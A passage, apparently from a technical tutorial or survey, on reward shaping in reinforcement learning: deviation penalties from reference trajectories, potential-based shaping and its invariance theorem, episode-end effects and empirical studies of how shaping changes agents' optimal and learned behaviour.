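With the squared nearest-point penalty, the straight route has a cost of $6 + 14\lambda$, the compromise $8 + 5\lambda$ and the reference 10. The straight route and the compromise have equal cost at $\lambda = 2/9$, and the compromise and the reference at $\lambda = 2/5$. The other thresholds are calculated in the same way.

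| Penalty | Straight is best | Compromise is best | Reference is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, nearest-point | below 2/9 | 2/9 to 2/5 | above 2/5 |
| Squared, time-indexed | below 1/13 | 1/13 to 1/8 | above 1/8 |
| Absolute, nearest-point | below 1/2 | never | above 1/2 |
| Exponential ($\sigma=1$), nearest-point | below 0.95 | never | above 0.95 |

At a weight of 0.15, the robot's best route is 6 steps long under one squared comparison and 10 under the other. A designer who switches from nearest-point to time-indexed comparison and keeps the old weight can therefore change the robot's behaviour substantially. The choice of penalty function also affects the best route. Squaring adds a small penalty for the first grid square of distance from the path and a larger one for the second, which favours a route that goes halfway. Under the absolute and exponential penalties, the halfway route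 is still penalised for five squares off the path and also takes two extra steps, so it is never the best route.

There is a simple limit on how much task reward the penalty can cost. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ from the task reward alone, and $D(\pi)$ its expected total deviation after applying $c$ and discounting. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the task and $\pi_\lambda$ the best policy with the penalty included. By definition, $\pi_\lambda$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ on the penalised objective:

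$$J(\pi_\lambda) - \lambda D(\pi_\lambda) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) - \lambda D(\pi^*).$$

Rearranging gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\lambda) \;\le\; \lambda\,\big(D(\pi^*) - D(\pi_\lambda)\big) \;\le\; \lambda D(\pi^*).$$

So the loss is at most the penalty that the task's best policy would incur. On the grid with $\lambda = 0.3$, the compromise loses 2 steps, and the first bound allows up to $0.3 \times (14-5) = 2.7$. The bound is most useful when we know roughly how far good behaviour departs from the reference. If it departs only a little, a modest weight can cause only a small loss.

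Good racing departs a long way from a reference line down the middle of the track, because the fastest line cuts across the track at every bend. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) discusses a racing-game agent whose reward favoured the middle of the track. The agent's designers reported that it did not find optimal trajectories, partly because "the car will always try to remain in the track center". Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed rewarded some habit of this kind as well as outcomes.

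### When the reference is already optimal

The bound also shows when the penalty is harmless. Suppose the world is deterministic, the robot always starts in the same state, and the reference is exactly the trajectory that an optimal policy $\pi^*$ produces. Then $D(\pi^*) = 0$, and for any other policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi) - \lambda D(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) \;=\; J(\pi^*) - \lambda D(\pi^*).$$

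The first step holds because the penalty is never negative, and the second because $\pi^*$ is optimal for the task. The reference therefore stays optimal at every penalty weight, and any other policy that is optimal with the penalty is equally good for the task. The argument holds for squared, absolute and exponential penalties and for both comparisons.

The penalty still removes alternative optimal routes. On an open grid there are 20 equally short routes from $(0,0)$ to $(3,3)$. If one is the reference, a deviation penalty leaves only that one optimal, whereas a potential-based version, which later gives the penalty back, would keep all 20 optimal. Losing the other 19 does no harm as long as nothing pushes the robot off its route.

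Even when the reference is optimal, the penalty can change the best policy if random disturbances put the robot in states that the reference doesn't cover. Suppose that on one trip in ten a passing trolley forces a warehouse robot into the next aisle, 3 metres from its path. It can carry on down that aisle and reach the bay in 10 steps, 8 of them 3 metres off the path, or turn back and rejoin the path, which takes 14 steps, 2 of them 3 metres off. If each step incurs a penalty of 1 plus $\lambda$ times the squared distance from the path in metres, the total is $10 + 72\lambda$ for carrying on and $14 + 18\lambda$ for turning back. Turning back is therefore the better choice when $\lambda$ is above $4/54$, or about 0.074. The robot then takes 4 extra steps on a tenth of its trips, even though it follows the reference perfectly on the rest.

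Control engineers have measured this effect by comparing tracking controllers with "economic" ones, which minimise the real running cost directly. *On MPC-based Strategies for Optimal Voltage References in DC Microgrids* (2023) compares the two on a small electricity network. The tracking controller aimed for voltages calculated in advance. With no disturbance, it lost 0.2% more energy in transmission than the economic controller. The difference grew to 2.6% with small random changes in demand, 9.3% with sudden large ones and 15.6% when a line failed, because the target voltages were nearly optimal only for the original conditions. Neither controller learned by trial and error, so these figures reflect the objectives more directly than most reinforcement learning results do.

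A tracking cost can produce the right recovery. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that an economic controller that settles at its best operating point is equivalent to a tracking controller with a suitably modified cost. The modified cost is derived from the task's own costs, so a Euclidean distance chosen for convenience would match it only by chance. Tracking is still the norm in many industries, according to *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023). A tracking controller's stability is easier to guarantee, and operators can more easily spot a fault in a process that is supposed to hold steady.

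### When standing still beats a detour

The robot on the grid had to keep moving. If it can wait, and there is no penalty for time, it can stand on the reference indefinitely with a nearest-point deviation of zero. Suppose the reference now runs straight from $(0,0)$ to $(6,0)$, with a wall below it and a pallet at $(3,0)$. The robot receives a reward of 1 for arriving. To get past the pallet, it has to spend three steps one square off the path, so its total is $1 - 3\lambda$. Waiting gives 0, which is better whenever $\lambda$ is above 1/3.

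A longer obstacle makes this much worse. If a rack blocks the first three rows, the robot has to go up 3 squares and come down again, and its squared deviations of 1, 4, 9, 9, 9, 4 and 1 add up to 37. Waiting is then best at any weight above 1/37, or about 0.027. With an absolute penalty, the total is 15 and the threshold is 1/15. So a weight that looks small when the robot is steering round pallets can stop it from ever going round a rack.

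Time-indexed comparison discourages waiting, because the reference keeps advancing while the robot waits. A constant penalty at every step also discourages it. The 2019 paper *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* uses such a penalty for a simulated boat, which could otherwise get zero reward by "simply standing still at a safe location". The paper sets the penalty so that, when the boat is perfectly aligned with its path and no obstacles are nearby, its net reward is zero at a tenth of its top speed.

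Havenstrøm, Rasheed and San (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Controller for 3D Path-following and Collision Avoidance*, measured how the weight on the path penalty affects necessary detours. They trained agents to steer a simulated underwater vehicle along a path with obstacles on it, using three different weights for the path penalty. This weight and the weight on a penalty for being close to obstacles summed to 1. The path penalty measured deviation indirectly, using squared errors in heading relative to a course that led back to the path. They tested each agent 100 times at each of four levels of difficulty.

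| Weight on the path | Reached the end without collision | Collided | Average distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 62% | 29% | 2.70 m |
| 0.5 | 86% | 11% | 3.63 m |
| 0.1 | 58% | 0.75% | 6.34 m |

The 58% is the mean of the four success rates for that weight, but the paper reports 54%. The agent with the highest path weight stayed closest to the path and hit obstacles most often. In a separate test, it also failed to escape a dead end, a hollow half-sphere 20 metres in radius, though the other two agents did. A conventional controller kept the vehicle at cruising speed, so the agents could not stop it.

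The lowest weight did badly because the reward had no term for arriving. Only the penalty for leaving the path guided the vehicle to its destination, so an agent trained with the lowest weight often missed the final point by more than the permitted metre. Removing the penalty would therefore not have solved this task unless the designers had also added a reward for arriving. The middle weight's advantage nearly disappeared at the hardest level, where the three success rates were 52%, 59% and 54%.

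An agent may fail to make a detour even when the penalty hasn't moved the optimum. In *Adaptive Leader-Follower Formation Control and Obstacle Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a simulated follower robot lost reward for its distance from a leader and gained reward for its distance from obstacles. It learned to copy the leader's movements exactly, although the obstacles blocked only the follower. The paper describes this as a local optimum that the agent failed to escape. If so, better exploration might have been enough, without changing the penalty's weight.

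### Ending early and putting off the end

An agent can escape a penalty that recurs at every step by crashing, if the crash ends the episode. Suppose the robot is 30 steps from the bay, each step gives a reward of −0.5, and a collision gives −20 and ends the episode. Driving to the bay returns −15, so the robot should drive. If 20 of those steps have to be 1 metre off the path, a penalty weight of 0.5 lowers the return from driving to −25, and the best policy is to hit the nearest shelf. Crashing becomes the better choice once the weight exceeds 0.25.

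A large enough crash penalty prevents this. If the penalty for each step is at most $c$, the discounted sum of all future penalties is at most $c/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100c$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. Crashing is never worthwhile if its penalty exceeds this bound. A squared distance has no maximum, so the designer must also cap the deviation penalty or limit how far the robot can stray.

An incentive to end episodes early may explain a failure in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026). At every step, a simulated robot arm received a penalty for its distance from the goal, plus a constant penalty. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and an agent without an extra term to keep it away from obstacles ended up colliding 100% of the time. In response, the designers let the arm pass through obstacles, with a penalty for each step inside one.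 The paper does not explain the failure, but if the goal were hard to reach, the reward would favour colliding to stop the per-step penalties.

Rewarding closeness has the opposite fault, because it can discourage the robot from finishing. Suppose the robot earns 1 at every step it stands on the reference, and arriving at the bay ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, standing next to the bay forever has a return of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so the robot should enter only if the reward for arriving exceeds 100. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two tests, one for each fault. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. In one test every reward is +1, so the agent should never enter the third state, and in the other every reward is −1, so it should enter immediately.

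Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found the same problem in imitation learning. They studied a method in which a discriminator rewards the agent for behaving like a demonstrator. In their example, the demonstrator moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal, but an agent can go back to the first state and repeat the first move before finishing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this loop gives a higher discounted return than the demonstrated path if the reward for the first move is more than about 2% of the reward for the last, even if going back earns nothing. With a fully trained discriminator, the first reward would be about 63% of the last.

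Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested how much the sign of the reward alone matters. They trained agents on five small grid tasks with a constant reward, which contains no information about the demonstrations. With a positive constant, the agents never succeeded on any task. With a negative constant, they succeeded every time in an empty room, where reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode. They never succeeded on a task that required opening a red door and then a blue one, where opening the blue door ended the episode. They succeeded 38% of the time on a task with four doors, where opening any door ended the episode but only the red one counted as success.

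Success in the empty room can make an agent look as if it has learned from a demonstration when it has only learned to stop losing reward. Jena and colleagues got the best results from a reward that could be positive or negative. Agents trained with it succeeded at least 91% of the time on all five tasks. Kostrikov and colleagues proposed learning a value for the end of the episode instead of treating it as zero. Agents trained with Jena and colleagues' version of that method did well in the empty room but succeeded only 26% of the time on the task with four doors, because the method did not distinguish well between different endings.

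A humanoid imitating a motion recording cannot prolong the episode, because the recording has a fixed length, so a positive reward only discourages it from falling over early. This is probably why positive rewards are so common in that field. *KinTwin* adds a constant to its squared penalties to keep the total generally positive, and *HuMBLE* has a separate survival reward. A robot that has to reach a goal can prolong the episode, and for this case *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recommends caution about any bonus that repeats at every step. A bonus given once for a milestone cannot build up, though it can still change which route is best.

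Ending the episode when the agent strays too far from the path combines the two effects. Kiemel and Kröger do this in one version of their path-tracking system, and their agent learns to avoid the cut-off. If an agent would earn an average reward of 1 per step over the 100 remaining steps, it loses 100 by crossing the limit, even if the deviation penalty is tiny. The agent also can't complete a detour wider than the limit at any penalty weight, even when the detour is necessary.

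Designers can catch many of these faults before training by calculating the returns of a few obvious behaviours by hand. Knox and colleagues did this for nine published driving rewards, comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half its journey and then crashes. Seven of the nine avoided making idleness attractive but gave the crash the higher return. Raising the crash penalty would fix the ranking, but Knox and colleagues acknowledge that it can cause a learner that still drives badly to get stuck not moving. They suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a low crash penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

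## When shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

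On each lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius, the bicycle moves 40 metres closer to a distant goal and then 40 metres further away. The agent earns reward for moving closer and loses none for moving away. If the goal is a kilometre away, 25 laps earn as much reward as riding straight to it, and the agent can keep circling to earn more.

The fault is easy to reproduce with current methods. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid to a goal through the only gap in a wall or a strip of lava. In 20 runs, the agents received a bonus for every move closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. None learned the task, and in nearly every test episode the agent went round in a loop. In another 20 runs, the penalty for moving away was about as large as the bonus for moving closer, and only three of those runs ended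 with a success rate below 10%.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are free of this fault in every environment. The designer first chooses a potential, a function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in state $s'$, it receives, on top of the task reward,

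$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The theorem is that a policy is optimal with $F$ if and only if it is optimal without it. This property, called policy invariance, holds however badly the designer chooses $\Phi$.

The proof consists of adding up the shaping rewards along any sequence of states:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

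The potential of each intermediate state appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so it cancels. If the task continues indefinitely and $\Phi$ is bounded, the factor $\gamma^T$ shrinks the last term to zero, and the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This also holds when transitions are random, because the sum is the same for every sequence of states that starts at $s_0$.

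Since all returns shift equally, a policy that falls 2 short of the best possible return with shaping also falls 2 short without it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the argument also applies to agents that see only part of their surroundings, although the original theorem was about policies that depend on the full state.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show the cancellation on a row of four positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If every move to the right also gives a bonus of 3, stepping right and then back left has a net reward of 1, so without discounting the best policy is to repeat these two moves forever. If the bonus instead comes from potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, stepping back left loses the 3 gained by stepping right, and the two moves have a net reward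 of −2, as in the original task.

Porteus published a similar theorem in 1975, before Ng and colleagues, and called it the transformation method. The online notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with the first formal account of this kind of result.

### The converse

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping reward does not have the potential form, adding it changes which policies are optimal for at least one combination of environment and task reward. It need not do so in every case. For example, a plain deviation penalty lacks the potential form but can be harmless when the reference is already optimal.

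The converse is easiest to see without discounting. If $F$ is not a difference of potentials, some two routes between the same two states have different totals of $F$, say 5 and 3. If an agent must choose between these routes and the task reward makes the second better by 1, adding $F$ makes the first better by 1. This shows that $F$ changes the best policy for some choice of environment and task reward, but it may not do so for the particular ones a designer is working with.

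So a designer who knows nothing about the environment needs the potential form to be sure of preserving the optimal policy. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number also preserves it, but adds no guidance. Knowing more about the task makes other reward changes possible. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies. Checking whether a change belongs to that set may be as hard as solving the task, so potentials remain the practical choice.

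Many designers shape rewards without any guarantee that the best policy will stay the same. Wang and colleagues had language models write reward functions. They acknowledge that these functions were not required to be potential-based and may change the best policy.

### Deviation as a potential

A deviation penalty can be put into this form by setting $\Phi(s) = -\lambda\,d(s)$, where $d(s)$ is the distance from the reference. The shaping reward is then

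$$F = \lambda\,d(s) - \gamma\lambda\,d(s').$$

The second term is the plain penalty for the new state, multiplied by $\gamma$. The first term, which a plain deviation penalty lacks, gives back the penalty for the previous state. A plain penalty reduces the agent's reward at every step it spends off the path, whereas the potential form reduces the reward when the agent moves away and restores it when the agent returns.

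On the grid from the previous section, where each step has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, the nearest-point distances give the following shaping rewards.

| Route | Distance after each step | Shaping reward at each step, divided by $\lambda$ | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0 | −1, −1, 0, 0, +1, +1 | −6 |
| Compromise | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, +1, 0 | −8 |
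| Reference | 0 throughout | 0 throughout | −10 |

The penalty on each route cancels completely by the time the route rejoins the path, so the returns are again −6, −8 and −10, and the straight route is best at every $\lambda$. With a plain penalty on the same distances, the reference became best above a weight of 1/2. Squared and exponential functions of distance work equally well as potentials, because the cancellation doesn't depend on which function is used.

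The refund also removes other distortions. If a trolley pushes the robot into the next aisle, the robot gets the same amount back whether it carries on or turns back, so it should take the shorter way to the bay. A robot facing a long rack no longer has a reason to wait on the path, because the detour adds no net penalty.

The potential $-\lambda d(s)$ is zero at every point of the reference, so it guides the agent onto the path but not along it. A better potential also subtracts the number of steps that remain on the reference after the point nearest the agent. On the grid, this potential rises from −10 at the start to 0 at the goal, so every route's return increases by 10 and the returns become 4, 2 and 0. The routes keep the same order, and the agent now receives reward for making progress along the path.

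The ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the highest expected return obtainable from each state. With that potential, an optimal action earns an expected shaped reward of zero and any other action earns less, so the agent hardly has to look ahead. Nobody knows this function before solving the task, but a reference trajectory is useful to the extent that closeness to it and progress along it predict the return the agent can obtain from its current state.

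### References that move

In a time-indexed comparison, the reference state changes at every step, so the potential changes too. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the theorem survives if the shaping reward is

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s),$$

so that the agent leaves each state at the potential it had on arrival. The terms then cancel as before, leaving $-\Phi_0(s_0)$ plus whatever remains at the end. The result also allows a designer to revise the reference during training, as Ota and colleagues did for their industrial arm with a plain penalty.

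*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps improving its potential function throughout training, and cites Devlin and Kudenko's theorem to argue that this should not bias the agent towards worse policies.

Software can easily break this guarantee. Many learning algorithms store old transitions and reuse them. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that the cancellation fails if a program recomputes $\Phi(s')$ with a newer potential but leaves $\Phi(s)$ as it was. If the new reference is a metre further from both states than the old one, a robot standing still gets the same shaping reward as if it had moved a metre off its path. Recomputing both terms with the current potential avoids this error. The agent then faces a series of slightly different shaped problems, each with the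 same optimal policies, but there is little theory on how well it will learn from them.

### The end of the episode

The proof assumed that the last term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, vanishes. In an episode of finite length it may not, and the agent's actions affect which state comes last. On the grid, with a squared, time-indexed deviation as the potential, a robot on the straight route reaches the goal after 6 steps, when the reference is still at $(4,2)$. The squared distance between them is 8, and no later step cancels this potential, so the robot loses $8\lambda$. The compromise route arrives after 8 steps, when the reference is at $(6,2)$, and loses $4\lambda$. Counting 1 per step, the total losses for the three routes are now $6+8\lambda$, $8+4\lambda$ and 10. Above $\lambda = 1/2$ the slowest route is best, so the shaping reward changes the optimum even though it has the right formula at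 every step.

Grześ's 2017 remedy is to set the potential to zero in every state that ends the episode. The shaping reward on the final step then cancels any remaining penalty, and the returns go back to −6, −8 and −10.

Training runs also cut episodes short at a time limit, and papers disagree about what the potential should be there. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, set it to zero there too, while Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave it unchanged. The right choice depends on the learning algorithm. If the algorithm ignores everything after the cut-off, any potential left at that point biases the return. If it adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, that estimate already subtracts the potential, so setting the potential to zero would subtract it twice.

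*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that under Grześ's rule, if a task gives a reward only at the goal, all episodes that start in the same state and miss the goal have the same return. An agent that almost reaches the goal therefore gets no higher return than one that wanders off. To avoid this, the paper's method keeps non-zero potentials at the end of the episode.

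The other side effect comes from crashes, which also end the episode. A robot 3 metres off its path gets $3\lambda$ back when it hits a shelf, which is more than it can earn in one step by driving back towards the path. Crashing is still not optimal, because driving back recovers the same amount and avoids the damage, but an agent early in training responds to the immediate reward.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured this in the lava task, using distance to the goal as the potential. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earned about 0.5 in shaping reward, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. In the first 500,000 training steps, agents with a view of 7 by 7 squares died in 22.5% of episodes without shaping and 53.3% with shaping based on straight-line distance. The extra deaths are harmless in a simulated grid, but such failures would matter for a robot that learns on real hardware.

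### Faster learning is not guaranteed

A potential can guide the agent without changing which policy is best by acting like a change to the agent's initial value estimates. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows this for agents that keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. An agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping that starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to its Q-values. With the usual ways of choosing actions, the two also behave identically. A deviation potential therefore amounts to an initial guess that states further from the reference are worse, which experience gradually corrects.

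Shaping can be unhelpful even when the potential is the optimal value function. Müller and Kudenko gave this potential to an agent on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its value estimates started at 0 or 0.01, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. At 1, every untried action looked better than the best action the agent had tried, so it had to try them all. At −1, the first action it tried looked good, so it kept repeating it. Müller and Kudenko recommend adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state to compensate for the starting estimates, though this can distort the reward for the final step.

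The choice of distance measure also matters. In the lava task with the larger view, Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents had an average success rate over training of 56% without shaping, 84% with a potential based on the shortest route round the lava, and 45% with one based on straight-line distance. With ten runs of each, the 45% is not clearly different from the 56%. All three rewards have practically the same optimal policy, but only the shortest-route potential guided the agents towards the gap.

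Even the shortest-route potential sometimes failed. When the obstacle was a wall and the agents saw only 5 by 5 squares, 3 of the 10 runs with this potential never learned the task, while all 10 runs without shaping did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that stands still at distance $d$ receives a shaping reward of $0.01\lambda d$ at every step. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than episodes that reached the goal. But when they shifted the potential so that standing still was penalised, 2 of 10 runs still failed, so the cause remains unknown.

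Because of discounting, shaping can also reward an agent for moving away from its reference. The shaping reward $\lambda(d - \gamma d')$ is positive whenever $d'$ is less than $d/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot 2 metres off its path can move up to 2 centimetres further away in a step and still receive a small positive reward. At 100 steps a second, it can drive away at 2 metres per second and be rewarded at every step. Shaping still leaves the ranking of policies over the whole episode unchanged, but the immediate reward favours the wrong action. Müller and Kudenko explain that every continuous potential has this problem for small enough changes.

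### A test on a humanoid

Most early tests of potential-based shaping used grids and other small problems. In 2023, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, by Jeon, Heim and colleagues, compared it with ordinary shaping on a simulated humanoid that had to run at a commanded speed and turning rate. Three extra rewards favoured an upright body, a body height of 0.6 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs, so they measured closeness to a fixed posture rather than to a trajectory. Jeon and colleagues trained ten robots with these rewards added directly at every step, ten with the rewards used as potentials, and ten without them.

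The potential form sped up learning only marginally. Its main benefit was more consistent results, with a variance in final performance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for no shaping. It was also much easier to tune. When Jeon and colleagues varied the shaping weights from a tenth to ten times their normal values, the results changed little with potentials, but with large direct weights the robots favoured posture over running. The reward for an upright body did the most harm, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

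The average body height shows the difference in bias. It was 0.596 metres with the direct reward, almost exactly the target, and 0.639 metres with the potential. Robots trained without shaping turned their legs inward, which probably helped them stay up early in training but made them fall in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this, but the potential did so without holding the robots to the designers' preferred height.

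However, the experiment did not test strict invariance. Jeon and colleagues found that learning was unstable when the shaping reward included the discount factor, so they used $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ instead, while the learning algorithm still discounted by 0.99. The sign errors described above are a likely reason for the instability. With the discount factor included, a robot at a potential of 0.9 would have to reach a potential above 0.909 in the next state for the shaping reward to be positive, which is a large improvement for one step when the robot acts 100 times a second.

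It is possible to work out how much invariance they gave up:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big(0.99\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big) + 0.01\,\Phi(s').$$

The bracketed term is the invariant shaping reward. The remaining term is the direct reward at a hundredth of the potential's weight. For body height, the weight was 2 in direct shaping and 1 in the potential, so the leftover bias was a 200th as strong as in direct shaping. Even with the potential at ten times its normal weight, the bias would have been only a 20th as strong. This probably explains much of why tuning was easy, and it suggests that a nearly invariant reward may be a good compromise in practice.

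### Turning any advice into a potential

It is often easier to say which actions are good than to devise a potential. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any such advice automatically. Their agent learns a potential $\Phi(s,a)$ for each action in each state, treating the advice $A(s,a)$ with its sign reversed as a reward. Once learning has settled,

$$\Phi(s,a) = -A(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s',a'),$$

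where $a'$ is the next action, averaging over chance. Rearranging gives $\gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a) = A(s,a)$, so the shaping reward equals the advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues believed that the optimal policy would stay the same as long as the potential started at zero.

If the advice is $-\lambda d$, the shaping reward settles at $-\lambda d$, which is the plain penalty for deviating from the reference trajectory. That penalty changes the best route across the grid, so a method that reproduces it cannot leave the best policy unchanged.

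Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in the proof in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). Shaping lowers each action's value by the current potential $\Phi_t(s,a)$, not the initial one. A potential that depends only on the state lowers the values of all actions in that state equally, but this one also depends on the action, so it lowers some values more than others and can change which action looks best.

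A test on a grid of four squares, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal, confirmed the flaw. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. Adding the current potential back when choosing actions fixed this, but the corrected agent learned more slowly with good advice than with no advice. The potential kept changing during training, so the amount added back did not match the amounts the agent had received.

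Behboudian and colleagues' replacement, called policy invariant explicit shaping, does not change the reward. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward, learns the value of the advice separately, and adds the two only when choosing an action. The weight on the advice falls steadily to zero, so the agent ends up acting on the task reward alone. In their tests, the agent learned faster with good advice and still found the shortest route with bad advice. However, they made the weight fall over about 5 episodes for the bad advice and 50 for the good, which a designer could not do without knowing how good the advice is.

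In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried explicit shaping and two other invariant methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for exploring. None of the three did better than simply adding the bonus.

One of these methods, from *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), adds the bonuses as usual and subtracts them all at the last step. Applied to a squared deviation penalty on the grid, it would subtract $14\lambda$ along the straight route and add $14\lambda$ back on arrival. With discounting, the amount added back must grow with the delay. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty from 1,000 steps earlier must be multiplied by about 23,000. Corrections that large would disrupt most learning algorithms, which may partly explain why such methods do poorly in long episodes.

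Forbes and colleagues' own method adjusts the bonus only when, by the agent's current estimates, it would change which action is best for the task. It did better than the plain bonus in the game. They also proved that the method permits shaping rewards that no potential can produce. This doesn't contradict the converse, because the method uses information about the particular task. The guarantee for the practical version depends on the agent's estimates, which are unreliable early in training. They tested the method with exploration bonuses, so how well it would work with a deviation penalty is still unknown.

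### A lasting wish to stay on the path

A penalty that leaves the best policy unchanged cannot express a lasting preference for staying on the reference path. If a warehouse manager wants robots to keep to marked lanes because people walk elsewhere, a deviation potential will not keep them there once they have learned a quicker way. Nor will it permanently restrain an agent that might misbehave far from familiar states.

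A designer who wants the best policy to stay closer to the reference can put that preference into the task reward. By the theorem, potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of whatever reward the designer starts with, including one that contains a plain deviation penalty. Suppose the designer of the grid robot decides that each squared unit of nearest-point deviation is as bad as 0.3 of a step. The total penalty, measured in steps, is then 10.2 for the straight route, 9.5 for the compromise and 10 for the reference, so the compromise is best. The designer can now add a deviation potential with a weight of 5, or 50, to help the robot learn, and the compromise remains best.

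Using two weights separates decisions that a plain penalty combines. The first weight sets how much task reward the robot should give up to stay near the reference path, and the second sets how strongly the reference should guide learning. With a plain penalty, one weight controls both, so a designer who raises it to speed up training also changes how much task reward the robot should give up.

Some designers want closeness to the reference trajectory only to break ties between equally quick routes. Potential-based shaping leaves those routes tied, so these designers need a plain penalty with a very small weight.

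Sometimes the task reward is too crude to preserve. *medR* (2026), which designs rewards for choosing medical treatments, starts from a reward based on whether the patient dies. The paper notes that keeping the best policy strictly unchanged makes sense only if that reward already defines ideal care. It therefore uses potentials that track the patient's condition to build a new reward rather than to preserve the old one.

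## Scoring well on closeness while failing the task

An agent never gets a plain deviation penalty back, so staying close to the reference becomes worth something in itself. Closeness is then a proxy, a computable quantity that training optimises in place of what the designer wants. Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy while doing badly by what the proxy stands for. The argument that deviation penalties lead to it has three premises:

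1. In the behaviour the designer has seen, staying closer to the reference goes with doing better at the task.
2. Training searches a much wider range of behaviour than the designer has seen.
3. Some of that wider range is closer to the reference and worse at the task.

If all three hold, training may select behaviour that follows the reference closely but fails the task. Suppose a designer records twenty people pressing a button and uses one recording as the reference. The other nineteen recordings differ from it by a few centimetres in places, but all of them end with the button pressed. The robot described earlier, which copies every frame except the press, matches the reference more closely than any of the other nineteen people.

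### How far the premises hold

Designers usually choose a reference because it succeeds, so behaviour very close to it will often succeed too. Further away, the link between closeness and success depends on the task and the distance measure. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) collected some evidence on this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, while looking for ways to detect bad policies. They trained between 10 and 23 policies on each of five flawed rewards, four for road traffic and one for epidemic control, and one author labelled each policy acceptable or problematic. They then measured how far each policy's choice of actions was from a trusted policy's.

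If closeness goes with success, problematic policies should be further away than acceptable ones. In random pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy, the problematic one was further away 88.9% of the time on one traffic task, 52.7% on another and 45.2% on the epidemic task. Chance would give 50%. These figures use the average distance over the whole run. With a second distance formula, replacing the average with the range (largest distance minus smallest) raised the epidemic figure from 59.5% to 88.1% but lowered one of the traffic figures from 74.6% to 57.1%. The distances compared actions, not positions, so the numbers don't carry over directly to reference trajectories, but they suggest that a designer should check whether closeness goes with success instead of assuming it.

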